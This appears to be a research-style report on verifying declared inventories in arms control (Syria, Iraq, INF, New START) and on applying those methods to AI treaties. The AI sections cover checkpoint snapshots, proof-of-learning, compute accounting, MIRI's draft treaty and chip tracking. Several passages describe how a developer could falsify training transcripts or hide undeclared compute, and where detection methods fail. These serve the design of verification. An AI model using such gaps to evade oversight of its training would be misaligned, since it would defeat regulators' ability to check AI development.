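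In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several undeclared locations, along with thousands of pages of documents. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were the same type as those used at Ghouta. In June the new government amended the old declaration, adding a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August.

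Ibrahim (2026) gives the latest official account in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, written for the Syrian state news agency. On 24 November, OPCW Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told member states that her staff had identified more suspected equipment earlier that month. She had also agreed with Syrian ministers to speed up the work.

### How one omission spreads doubt

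A proven omission can greatly change what an inspector should believe about whoever wrote the list. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she sees a 10% chance that a government is concealing things. A concealing government would falsify 30% of its entries, while an honest one would get 1% wrong by mistake. Before she checks anything, she should expect 3.9% of the entries to be false.

She then checks one entry at random and finds it false. She should now put the chance that the government is concealing things at 77%, and expect about 23% of the unchecked entries to be false, roughly six times the share she expected before the check. To bring the chance of concealment back down to 10%, she would have to check ten more entries and find all of them true. The example assumes that a concealing government places its false entries at random. A careful government would put them where checking is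 hardest, so finding ten easily checked entries true would lower the chance of concealment by less than calculated here.

Regaining credibility also depends on having declared entries that inspectors can check. Iraq had burned or buried much of the evidence, so inspectors could not confirm enough of its declarations to offset the lies. South Africa's uranium figures also contained discrepancies, but the IAEA suspected poor bookkeeping, and South African officials helped it find the cause. After 1995, Iraq could not expect inspectors to give the same weight to an innocent explanation for 6,500 missing bombs.

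When inspectors doubt that a declaration is complete, they seek access to places it does not list. In Iraq, UNSCOM concluded that the security services had hidden weapons and documents, and from 1996 it sought entry to the offices of the units that guarded Saddam Hussein. Iraq objected that the inspectors were spying, and in early 1999 American officials told reporters that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover for eavesdropping. Because Iraq had lied about its weapons, it faced demands for access that could expose unrelated secrets, and protecting those secrets gave it a separate reason to refuse.

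Distrust can also lead to the removal of a state's nuclear material. Kelley notes that South Africa could keep large amounts of highly enriched uranium under ordinary inspection, whereas the IAEA removed tonnes of nuclear material from Iraq after the 1991 war.

### Was hostility the real cause?

The three governments that gave bad declarations were also hostile to the countries pressing for inspection, so the faulty declarations may have been only a symptom of that hostility. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm* supports this view, finding that technical capability never limited the success of the four nuclear missions it compares and that the state's desire to demonstrate compliance mattered most.

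In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, rejected the view that sanctions on Iraq should end once it had met its disarmament obligations. Iraq therefore had little to gain from an honest declaration. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein also wanted Iran to believe he might still have banned weapons. On Syria, Russia's ambassador to the UN accused the OPCW of politicising its work and dragging it out for more than a decade, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

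In Iraq, nuclear inspectors and inspectors of chemical and biological weapons faced the same government, with the same enemies and the same threat of war, but the nuclear inspectors got much further. Kelley, who took part in the inspections, writes that by 2003 the IAEA could thoroughly document that Iraq had no nuclear programme of any kind. Blix's team, working in the same months, could not reach an equivalent conclusion about anthrax. The nuclear declaration had been rebuilt over six years with the help of physical evidence, while much of the evidence about biological weapons had been dumped in the ground in 1991. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear programmes need large plants and leave lasting traces, while anthrax is easier to make and hide. But it shows that once the evidence has gone, technique rather than politics can become the main limit on verification, a possibility that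 researchers who study only nuclear missions are likely to miss.

Syria offers a clearer test, because the hostility largely ended in December 2024 while the declaration stayed the same. Inspectors then found bombs at undeclared sites, which contradicts Russia's charge and shows that at least some of their questions had a basis. The new government has an interest in blaming the old one and had controlled the country for 17 months before the discovery, so there is reason to examine the evidence closely. But this hardly explains away chemical agents in buried barrels and munitions and papers at several sites.

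The change of government also shows how much hostility had hindered inspections. OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a decision of its governing council, refers to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the former regime. Inspectors found more undeclared weapons in a few weeks of May 2026 than in most of those years.

Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) described full access to sites and people in June 2025, yet 19 issues were open then and 19 were still open the following May. The new officials had not written the declaration and could not simply correct it from memory. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that they handed over more than 100,000 documents, but that their foreign minister said Assad's government had hidden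 or destroyed other records. At the pace of the first 14 months, inspectors would need about seven years to visit each of the 126 or more declared and suspected locations once.

The war caused some of this delay. Landmines and Israeli air strikes hindered the work, and the OPCW withdrew its staff for several weeks in spring 2026 because of threats in the region. Hostility had kept inspectors out for years, and because Syria's declaration was false, they still had to search once they could enter. An honest declaration in 2013 would have identified which of the hundred extra locations mattered while the people who had worked there were still in their posts.

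### The Additional Protocol

The cases of Iraq and North Korea led to changes in the rules for nuclear inspection. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited a few declared buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, while Iraq did secret work in other buildings nearby.

In February 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites, and the agency used this power against North Korea a year later. Kelley considers that power nearly defunct. He counts only two uses, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and argues that the agency has forfeited the power through disuse. A demand for a special inspection is close to an accusation, and the state's response may cause a diplomatic crisis.

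The board approved the model text of the additional protocol in May 1997. The protocol makes wider access routine, so an inspector can ask to see a place without accusing anyone. Three of its provisions correspond closely to the earlier failures.

| What had gone wrong | What the Additional Protocol requires |
|---|---|
| Iraq did secret work in buildings next to declared ones | The state describes every building on a nuclear site, and inspectors already there can ask to enter any of them at two hours' notice |
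| Iraq developed enrichment equipment without having to report it | The state declares the manufacture of key equipment and related research, even where no nuclear material is present |
| North Korea refused access to suspected waste sites | The agency can name other locations for environmental sampling, and a state that cannot give access must try to satisfy it at adjacent places or by other means |

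Elsewhere the usual notice is 24 hours. The state can arrange the visit to keep inspectors from seeing commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a bomb, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

The protocol also bars the agency from "mechanistically or systematically" verifying the additional information. Inspectors ask for access when an entry conflicts with other evidence or when they want to rule out undeclared work, rather than checking every workshop and research project on the list.

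A government with something to hide can decline to sign the protocol, and wider access cannot restore lost evidence. Even if inspectors could have entered every building at Tuwaitha with two hours' notice, they would have been no better able than Blix to determine how much anthrax Iraq had poured into the soil twelve years earlier.

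## The INF and START treaties: exchanged inventories and limited inspections

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and gave both countries three years to destroy the ones they had. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles before either side inspected anything. The weapons were still at their bases, so inspectors could compare each entry with the object it described, whereas inspectors in South Africa and Iraq had to work out what had existed after it was already gone. The START treaty of 1991 and the New START treaty of 2010 used much the same method to limit long-range nuclear weapons.

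### Counting the missiles in 1988

The INF Treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, and both governments exchanged updated lists that day. According to an inspection history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the lists gave each site's latitude and longitude to the second and the number and type of items there, with diagrams marking the boundary inside which inspectors could search. The United States declared 2,332 items at 31 sites, including 846 missiles and 289 launchers. The Soviet Union declared 5,439 items at 130 sites, including 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers. Official counts of the Soviet sites vary with the definition. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) counts 133 bases at 117 sites.

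Baseline inspections ran from 1 July to 29 August. American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams made 31. Votkinsk, a missile assembly plant where American inspectors were setting up permanent monitoring, was the only Soviet site without a baseline inspection. The two sides recorded 7,681 items, 90 fewer than the 7,771 on their lists. The published history gives no reason for the gap, but the Soviet Union had begun destroying missiles before the inspections ended, so a shortfall of about 1% need not mean that any entry was false.

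Inspectors also had to be able to identify what they were counting, so the lists gave the length, diameter and weight of each type of missile. Each side sent one team to check these figures. The American team went to six Soviet sites and measured a missile, a launcher and a piece of equipment picked at random from each missile group. All later American teams used these measurements as their standard.

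The declared dimensions also limited the search. Inspectors could look inside any building, container or vehicle on the site that was large enough to hold a listed item, but they had no right to open a filing cabinet. The host could therefore keep its papers private without making the count less reliable.

### From the airport to the count

After the baseline, each side could make a fixed number of inspections a year at short notice. To illustrate one with invented numbers, suppose the June 1988 list gives 27 SS-20s, mobile missiles with three warheads each, at a Siberian base. The Soviet Union has since reported sending six away for destruction, so the current entry is 21.

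Up to ten American inspectors could land at Ulan-Ude, the entry point for the eastern Soviet Union, without saying in advance which site they wanted to inspect. They then had 24 hours to name one. Once they did, the Soviets had to stop moving missiles out of the site and had nine hours to get the team there. General Vladimir Medvedev, who headed the Soviet inspection centre, described this timetable in an interview reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Once there, the inspectors had up to 24 hours to walk the site with its diagram, tape measures and scales, checking every space large enough to hide a missile or missile stage.

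If the inspectors count 21 missiles, the entry is correct. A 22nd would be undeclared, and a count of 20 would mean one missile had gone somewhere the Soviet Union had not reported. If something remains unclear, the hosts photograph it with the inspectors' Polaroid camera, and both team leaders sign a report that records the question. Their governments can then raise the question with a joint commission in Geneva.

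Counting was harder where the Soviet Union had converted SS-20 bases to house the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Both missiles travelled in sealed canisters, and the Americans worried that an SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20. The SS-25 had one warhead and the SS-20 had three, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. In 1989 a team measured known examples of both to provide a benchmark. Later inspectors took readings outside a canister, and if the readings were within 50% of the benchmark, the canister could stay shut. Inspectors could also choose one canister at random for the hosts to open.

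### Why twenty visits a year could be enough

The INF Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the United States made 851 inspections of all kinds over the 13 years, and the Soviet Union and its successor states made 540. Most inspections therefore fell outside the quota. These included baseline inspections and visits to watch the destruction of missiles or confirm that a base had closed.

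With 20 visits a year, American inspectors had only a 15% chance of reaching any particular one of the 133 declared Soviet facilities. The sampling formula used for nuclear stores gives roughly an 80% chance that they would reach at least one of any ten. The quota was therefore weak against a small violation at a single facility but fairly strong against one that needed many. The Soviets could not know which facility the inspectors would name, so they had to keep every entry in their inventory accurate.

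The INF Treaty gave inspectors no right to visit undeclared sites, even suspicious ones, so each side relied on satellites and other intelligence to find unlisted missiles. Missiles of this size need large vehicles, garages, crews and test flights, which are hard to hide for years. The lists also helped analysts, who could study how a declared base looked from above and search for similar unlisted sites.

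Satellites could not check the declared numbers for every type of weapon. In the START talks, the two sides planned to declare how many nuclear cruise missiles they would deploy at sea. The Congressional Budget Office warned that nobody could verify these figures with confidence, because satellites could not easily count the missiles or tell nuclear from conventional ones, and the plan allowed no inspections. Each side would largely have had to trust the other's declaration.

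Satellites also could not see inside a crate leaving a factory. The INF Treaty therefore let each side station up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other's country. The Americans watched Votkinsk, which assembled the permitted SS-25 and had once assembled the banned SS-20. The Soviets watched a former rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah.

### What the inspections cost

The Congressional Budget Office estimated the American costs in 1990, partly from experience and partly from forecasts. The estimates include some staff and aircraft that the government would have paid for anyway.

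| Activity | One-time cost, millions of 1990 dollars | Yearly cost, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and close-out inspections at Soviet bases | 15–25 | – |
| Short-notice inspections at Soviet bases | – | 1–2 |
| Watching the plant at Votkinsk | 45–50 | 10–20 |
| Hosting the Soviet watch at Magna | 105–110 | 20–30 |
| Whole treaty, including destruction of missiles | 300–520 | 35–75 |

Short-notice inspections, at 20 a year, cost roughly $50,000 to $100,000 each. Keeping inspectors at Votkinsk cost about ten times as much a year as all the short-notice inspections of Soviet bases combined. The office gives a reported cost of $100 million for securing communications around Magna against eavesdropping by Soviet inspectors. That is at least four times its estimate for checking the entire Soviet list on the ground.

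Monitoring at Votkinsk also led to a dispute over secrets. The United States developed an X-ray machine, at a cost of about $40 million, to make sure that no SS-20 left the plant inside the casing of an SS-25. The Soviet Union feared that the images would reveal the design of the permitted missile. Its own inspectors at Magna used no such machine and relied on visual inspection.

Congress found in a statute (GovInfo) that INF verification was already putting "severe stress" on personnel, and that START might soon need more people with the right technical and language skills than the government had.

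Checking a known site against a current list entry took less labor than watching a factory for missiles not yet on any list. The first took ten people and a day on the ground, while the second took a permanent staff. These figures don't show how much money the lists saved, because nobody ran the same inspections without them.

### New START: more reporting, fewer inspectors

New START took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Both sides wanted simpler and less costly verification than under START, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018). They kept a shared database of the numbers, locations and technical features of their weapons and exchanged new totals twice a year. Each side could make 18 inspections a year.

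Between exchanges, the two sides kept the database current by notifying each other of changes. One such change was a heavy bomber leaving its home country for more than 24 hours, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Hits 1,000 Notifications*. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reports that the two countries had exchanged 19,852 notifications and carried out 328 inspections by early 2020. That is about six notifications a day, and about 60 for every inspection. *New START expires*, an article on the Uzbek website buzb.uz, gives a later total of more than 25,000 notifications.

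Each missile also had a unique identifier. If a base should have 20 missiles, a count can confirm only that 20 are there, and a cheating country might move the same missiles from base to base ahead of the inspectors. Identifiers let inspectors check which missiles are present. If they find a missile that the database places at another base, and no notification explains the move, their finding conflicts with the database.

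With better reporting, the Americans could do without the permanent watch at Votkinsk, which the Bush administration had agreed to end and Russia refused to restore. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant so that American satellite operators knew when to look, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains. To detect a missile that left without notice, the United States relied on identifiers and inspections at the bases.

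Inspectors had to do more to verify warhead numbers under New START than under START. START assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so counting launchers gave the total. New START limited the warheads actually deployed, so inspectors had to check what was on the missiles. At a base with deployed missiles, they chose one missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

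### Missiles missing from the list, and a banned one

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty, START or New START. He writes that these verification systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This is encouraging, but the record he reviewed would not include a violation that nobody detected.

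The 1988 INF list omitted some missiles. In 1990 East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria disclosed that they held SS-23s, one of the banned Soviet types. The Soviet government said it had transferred them before signing the treaty and so had no duty to declare them. During the baseline inspections, American inspectors had thoroughly checked the declared Soviet sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, but they did not find the small number of undeclared missiles, which belonged to the host countries' own armies.

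The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, long after the banned missiles were gone. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new ground-launched cruise missile within the prohibited range. American intelligence had detected the violation without inspectors, but Russia denied it and kept the missile. The United States withdrew in response, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019 (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019).

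### Scoring treaties against one another

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six features, including how many verification methods an agreement provides, how much access inspectors get, and whether a state can delay or refuse an inspection. START scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scored 48.82, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no agreed verification system, scored 18.82.

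Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores of the American-Soviet treaties to political symmetry, since each side had the same reason and ability to insist on strict checks.

The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure what a treaty permits rather than what inspectors detected or spent. None of the six features measures how detailed the initial declaration was, so the ranking can't show whether fuller lists made checking cheaper. New START, however, was designed to cost less than START and still scored less than two points lower.

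### Losing the inspections, then the lists

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred inspectors from its sites, and in November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's joint commission, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024). From March 2020 until early 2023, the two sides kept exchanging data and notifications that neither could check by inspection.

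The number of warheads was the hardest figure to verify, because satellites can see a silo but not how many warheads are on the missile inside. In March 2022 Russia declared 1,474 deployed warheads on 526 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Adding 77 warheads would have put Russia over the treaty's limit of 1,550.

Ten of the 18 yearly inspections could go to bases with deployed weapons. If Russia had added one warhead to each of 77 missiles, and inspectors had picked ten of the 526 weapons at random, they would have had about a 79% chance of finding at least one altered missile within a year. If Russia had added three warheads to each of 26 missiles, the chance would have been about 40%. The calculation assumes all the weapons were alike, which they were not. But without inspections, the chance of finding an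 extra warhead this way was zero. The State Department reported that Russia might have exceeded the limit, according to The Washington Times (2023).

In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, and Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States stopped sending notifications on 1 June, although notices of missile test launches continued under an older agreement. Each side still had its satellites but no longer had a current list to compare with the images. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, warns that losing this information encourages each side to plan for the worst case.

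New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that some had already called it a "zombie" treaty because it had limits but no working inspections. Verification had ended three years earlier, and the expiry removed the legal limits and the joint commission. At the pace of the treaty's first nine years, the two countries would have exchanged nearly 6,000 notifications between June 2023 and the expiry. The old lists are now so out of date that a new treaty would have to start with a new baseline.

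## Declaring a training run so that it can be checked

An inspector can count missiles years after a factory made them, but nobody can tell from a model's weights what data or how much computation went into training it. Once the training run ends, the developer uses the chips for other work. To check how the model was trained, an inspector needs a record that the developer has to keep during the run.

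### Snapshots and transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how such a record might work. At random moments, software built into each AI chip would pause the chip and save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each snapshot would hold only a slice of the weights. But even a slice contains millions or billions of numbers, which a different training run would almost certainly not reproduce.

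The chip also computes a hash of the snapshot, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same hash. The chip stores the hash where the developer can't alter it, or sends it to a server that the inspector trusts. The hash then serves as a commitment, because if the inspector later asks for the snapshot, only the original file will match.

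The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the code and settings, the training data in the order they were used, and the intermediate models saved during training, known as checkpoints. For each snapshot that the inspector finds on a chip, the developer has to supply a transcript of the training that led to it. Governments would also keep a directory of who owns which chips, so that the inspector can pick chips at random to examine.

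The transcript makes re-execution possible. An inspector with the right code, data and checkpoint can repeat a stretch of training, whereas the IAEA could not repeat the 1978 operation of South Africa's enrichment plant.

### Four things to establish

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals, and re-execution serves only one of them. Each subgoal has its own main method and weak point.

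| What the inspector has to establish | Main technical method | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses took place as described | Repeating sampled parts | No proof that false records will always fail |
| Declared uses obeyed the rules | Testing the declared models, data and code | Few secure places to run the tests, and imperfect tests |
| Known clusters had no other large use | Compute accounting | Rough estimates of how much work chips did |
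| No large cluster is missing from the declaration | Chip inventories | Chips that manufacturers sold before anyone kept track |

Inspectors can work on all four at once, which shortens the process, and they can skip some if the claim is narrow. For example, they don't need to search for hidden clusters when a developer only wants to show how it trained one particular model, but they do when a government has promised not to train a certain kind of model, because that promise covers every chip the government controls.

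### Repeating three per cent of a run

Here is an invented example of the first subgoal. A developer divides a run into 10,000 equal segments and saves a checkpoint at the end of each. The transcript is false for 100 of the segments, or 1% of the run.

The inspector chooses a segment at random, loads the checkpoint from its start, and runs the declared code on the declared data. If *W* is the checkpoint that the developer saved at the end of the segment and *W*′ is the result of the repetition, the segment passes when

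‖*W* − *W*′‖ < ε.

The left-hand side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is a small tolerance. Jia and colleagues published this test in 2021 as "proof-of-learning", a way for developers to prove that a model was theirs. An inspector who repeats about 295 segments has a 5% chance of missing all 100 false ones, according to the sampling formula used for nuclear stores. This repeats about 3% of the run's computation.

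That is a large saving, but 3% of a big run is still a lot of computation. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, it is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as it took to train OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would need about three and a half days at full speed, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach full speed. The developer also loses some time to taking snapshots and pays to store the checkpoints. Shavit remarks that developers would accept a total overhead of 1% much more easily than 20%.

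The inspector also needs somewhere to run the checks, and Shavit proposes a trusted cluster with no outside connection. The developer first hands over only hashes of the transcript. Later it loads the real files into the cluster, which compares them with the hashes, reruns the chosen segments and reports whether they passed. The inspector never sees the data. She can also use the cluster to run other programs, such as ones that measure the model's abilities or search the data for forbidden material, which would serve the second subgoal.

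Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector supply and guard the chips, while the developer controls what leaves the room. The chips may have to be the same kind as the developer's for the results to match, and an inspector may not trust the company that made them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". The alternative is to rely on security features inside ordinary chips. The British government's AI Security Institute has tried some of these in a pilot with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues note that Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology.

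### What the 5% depends on

The inspector must choose the segments at random, after the developer has handed over the whole record. If the developer can predict her choice, or can say that some segments are unavailable, she may never check the false ones, no matter how many others she repeats. The IAEA had this problem with North Korea's fuel rods in 1994.

The developer also has to commit to the transcript before it learns which segments the verifier has chosen to check. Otherwise, it could replace a false segment in time. Hashing the transcript prevents this and takes very little computation. But a hash proves only that a file has not changed since the developer hashed it, and the file may have been false from the start. Shavit therefore suggests that developers commit to their settings and data before training begins. At that point nobody knows what weights the run will produce or when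 the chips will take snapshots, so it is very hard to prepare a false record that ends with the right weights.

It is unclear how a developer could commit to its training data in advance for reinforcement learning, because the model often generates that data as it trains. Baker and colleagues mention that the developer could share intermediate results with the inspector more often, which would at least show that those results existed by a certain time.

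Repeating the training must also give nearly the same result. Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. To three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums among many parallel units and may combine the parts in a different order each time, so two repetitions of the same run gradually diverge even when no one has cheated.

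The tolerance ε allows for this drift. If it is too tight, honest segments fail, and if it is too loose, false ones pass. An inspector who recognised a false segment only half the time would have a 23% chance of missing all 100 after 295 checks, and would need about twice as many checks to bring that chance back to 5%. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments the random drift was small compared with the signs of a false record. This is encouraging, but researchers have done few such experiments.

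Even exact repetition shows only that the declared code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next. The developer may not have produced the checkpoints that way. Researchers have already found false records that passed the original proof-of-learning test. Shavit's inspector faces a better-prepared opponent than Jia's did, because a developer knows its own true transcript and might spend more on a false one than the original run cost.

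In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed a stricter method called proof-of-training-data. The model has to start from verifiably random weights and train on its data in a verifiably random order. The inspector also checks whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it should have trained on most recently, as models normally do. Tests like this need little computation, so they can cover every segment. This matters because a random sample will usually miss a falsehood that affects only one or two segments.

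Baker and colleagues consider these defences powerful but note that they rest on rules of thumb, so somebody may find a way around them. The inspector has one lasting advantage, which is that the developer must commit to its transcript without knowing all the tests she will use. She can keep some of them secret, as the IAEA does. She might also arrange for the files to stay in secure storage and test them again when methods improve, so a developer that passes this year can't be sure of passing in five years.

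### Records kept from the start

A developer that saves only its final model can still write an account of the run afterwards, but the inspector has no earlier checkpoint to start from. To check a week in the middle, she would have to repeat all the training before it, and the drift would build up along the way.

The table, again with invented numbers, shows how the number of saved checkpoints changes the inspector's work. In each case 1% of the run is false and the inspector wants a 95% chance of finding it. The calculation assumes that the false part fills whole segments and that repeating a false segment always exposes it. Each checkpoint takes one terabyte, though Shavit expects some to need several.

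| Checkpoints saved | Segments to repeat | Share of the run's computation | Storage, terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300 | 0.3% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 296 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 259 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 95 | 95% | 100 |
| Final model only | Whole run | 100% | 1 |

Saving 10,000 checkpoints instead of 100 cuts the inspector's computation to about a thirtieth, but the developer needs a hundred times as much storage, most of it only until the inspection ends. Developers already save some checkpoints so that they can resume after a hardware failure, and an inspector could use those to examine a run that took place before any rules existed. With 100 or so checkpoints, though, she would have to repeat almost all of the run.

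More storage can't replace evidence of when records were made. If a developer computes its hashes a year after a run, it can show that the record hasn't changed since then, but not that it stayed the same during the year before. A chip also can't take a snapshot of weights it no longer holds. If a developer neglected its records during training, its inspectors would face much the same task as the IAEA did with South Africa's poorly measured depleted uranium.

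### Declaring the code before the run begins

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, wants developers to declare a training run before they start it. Its draft treaty appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that AI much more intelligent than humans could cause human extinction, and propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building it until developers can do so safely.

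The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it to a new international agency first, while smaller runs need no report. The report must include all the training code and an estimate of the total computation. The agency's staff must also get supervised access to all the data, with a log of who looked at what and safeguards against copying. The agency can refuse permission for the run if its staff don't get enough access.

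If the agency hasn't answered within 30 days, the run may go ahead. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes, although the government concerned may appeal excessive delays. During the run, the agency can ask for checkpoints and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities. Developers often adjust a run partway through, so the agency would approve a set of small changes in advance and the developer would report the ones it made.

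Because the agency already has the code, a developer can't write it afterwards to fit the results. Shavit's commitments serve the same purpose, but his plan has the developer hand over only hashes, while MIRI's agency would receive code its staff can read. The draft requires the agency to keep this information confidential unless it finds a violation, in which case it gives all the parties enough information to judge for themselves. Disclosure to the agency would still expose much of what a company regards as its advantage, though less than a plan to let rivals see all AI research.

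The upper limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that two existing models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the draft would have banned both. The limit would mainly act as a prohibition for the most advanced developers, and the declarations would come from people training smaller models. Checking those declarations would take little compute. Repeating 3% of the largest permitted run would take 1,000 H100s about eight hours at full speed. But the draft leaves the details of monitoring to a future annex, so it doesn't specify how much of a run inspectors would repeat, or where.

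### Computing power that the declaration leaves out

Even if every declared run passes, the developer may have used the same chips for something else. Compute accounting is meant to reveal such use, starting from logs of what the chips did. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 guide to the report by Scher and Thiergart, proposes that data centres keep these logs and that inspectors repeat a fraction of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust.

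To see how much chip time remains unexplained, the inspector has to convert declared computation into time. One of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe uses

*h* = *W* / (*R* × *u*),

where *W* is the declared number of operations, *R* is the most that one chip can do in an hour, *u* is the utilisation, meaning the fraction of that maximum which the program achieves, and *h* is the number of chip-hours that the declared work explains.

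Suppose a developer runs a cluster of 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days, and declares 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP of work. At 40% utilisation, that work would take about 810,000 chip-days. The 90,000 left unaccounted for would be enough for a run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times MIRI's upper limit. If the inspector instead assumes 45% utilisation, the unaccounted-for time doubles to 180,000 chip-days.

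A small error in the utilisation figure can make an honest account look suspicious or hide a serious gap. Baker and colleagues put utilisation between below 1% and around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and programming. The cautious assumption is that the developer's programs were as efficient as possible, but this makes every company with slow software appear to be hiding something.

Other measurements could narrow the range. Inspectors might estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, or check whether the pattern of power use and data traffic over time fits the declared job. But power use also depends on temperature and the kind of arithmetic, and nobody has yet shown that the power and traffic patterns are hard to imitate. Achieving a small margin of error might require a sensor on each chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Baker and colleagues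 think the approach suits agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared work.

For the totals in compute accounting to add up, a developer would also need records of everything its chips did outside training, including answering users' questions. Publishing how a company uses its computing power would give an inspector the totals but no computation to repeat.

Shavit's snapshots offer a more direct way to find an undeclared run. If the inspector examines one of the chips that took part, she will probably find a hash that no declared transcript can explain. Let *q* be the fraction of the owner's chips in the run, *T* its length in days, *f* the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and *p* the detection probability she wants. If she inspects once per period of length *T*, the number of chips to examine is

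*s* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*(1 − e^(−*fT*))).

The term in the inner brackets is the chance that a chip took at least one snapshot during the run. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average and the run lasts 30 days, that chance is 95%. If an owner of 100,000 chips uses 1% of them for the run, the inspector must examine about 240 chips that month to have a 90% chance of finding it. A larger run uses more chips, so the inspector can examine fewer to have the same chance of finding it.

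Shavit used this method to estimate how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. To detect a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. Ten million is probably too low by now, since Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Shavit's estimate also assumes that every chip has the snapshot software, which existing chips lack.

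Scher and Thiergart describe an option that requires less disclosure. Chips in a large training run must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chip that answers questions in text sends out very little. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer questions but could not combine efficiently for a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the data centre but not access to the developer's code.

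### Chips missing from the inventory

Scher and Thiergart recommend looking for chips that the inspector doesn't know about by tracking the chips themselves rather than searching for secret data centres. A developer can increasingly spread training over many sites, none of which looks unusual, whereas advanced chips come from very few factories. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide in 2023 that could make the necessary chips.

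An inspectorate could count the chips as they leave those factories and record each sale, resale and loss. Each chip has its own serial number, so inspectors could pick numbers at random and ask the registered owners to produce those chips, much as American inspectors checked Russian missiles against the identifiers in the New START database. If a chip were missing, its last registered owner would have to explain why.

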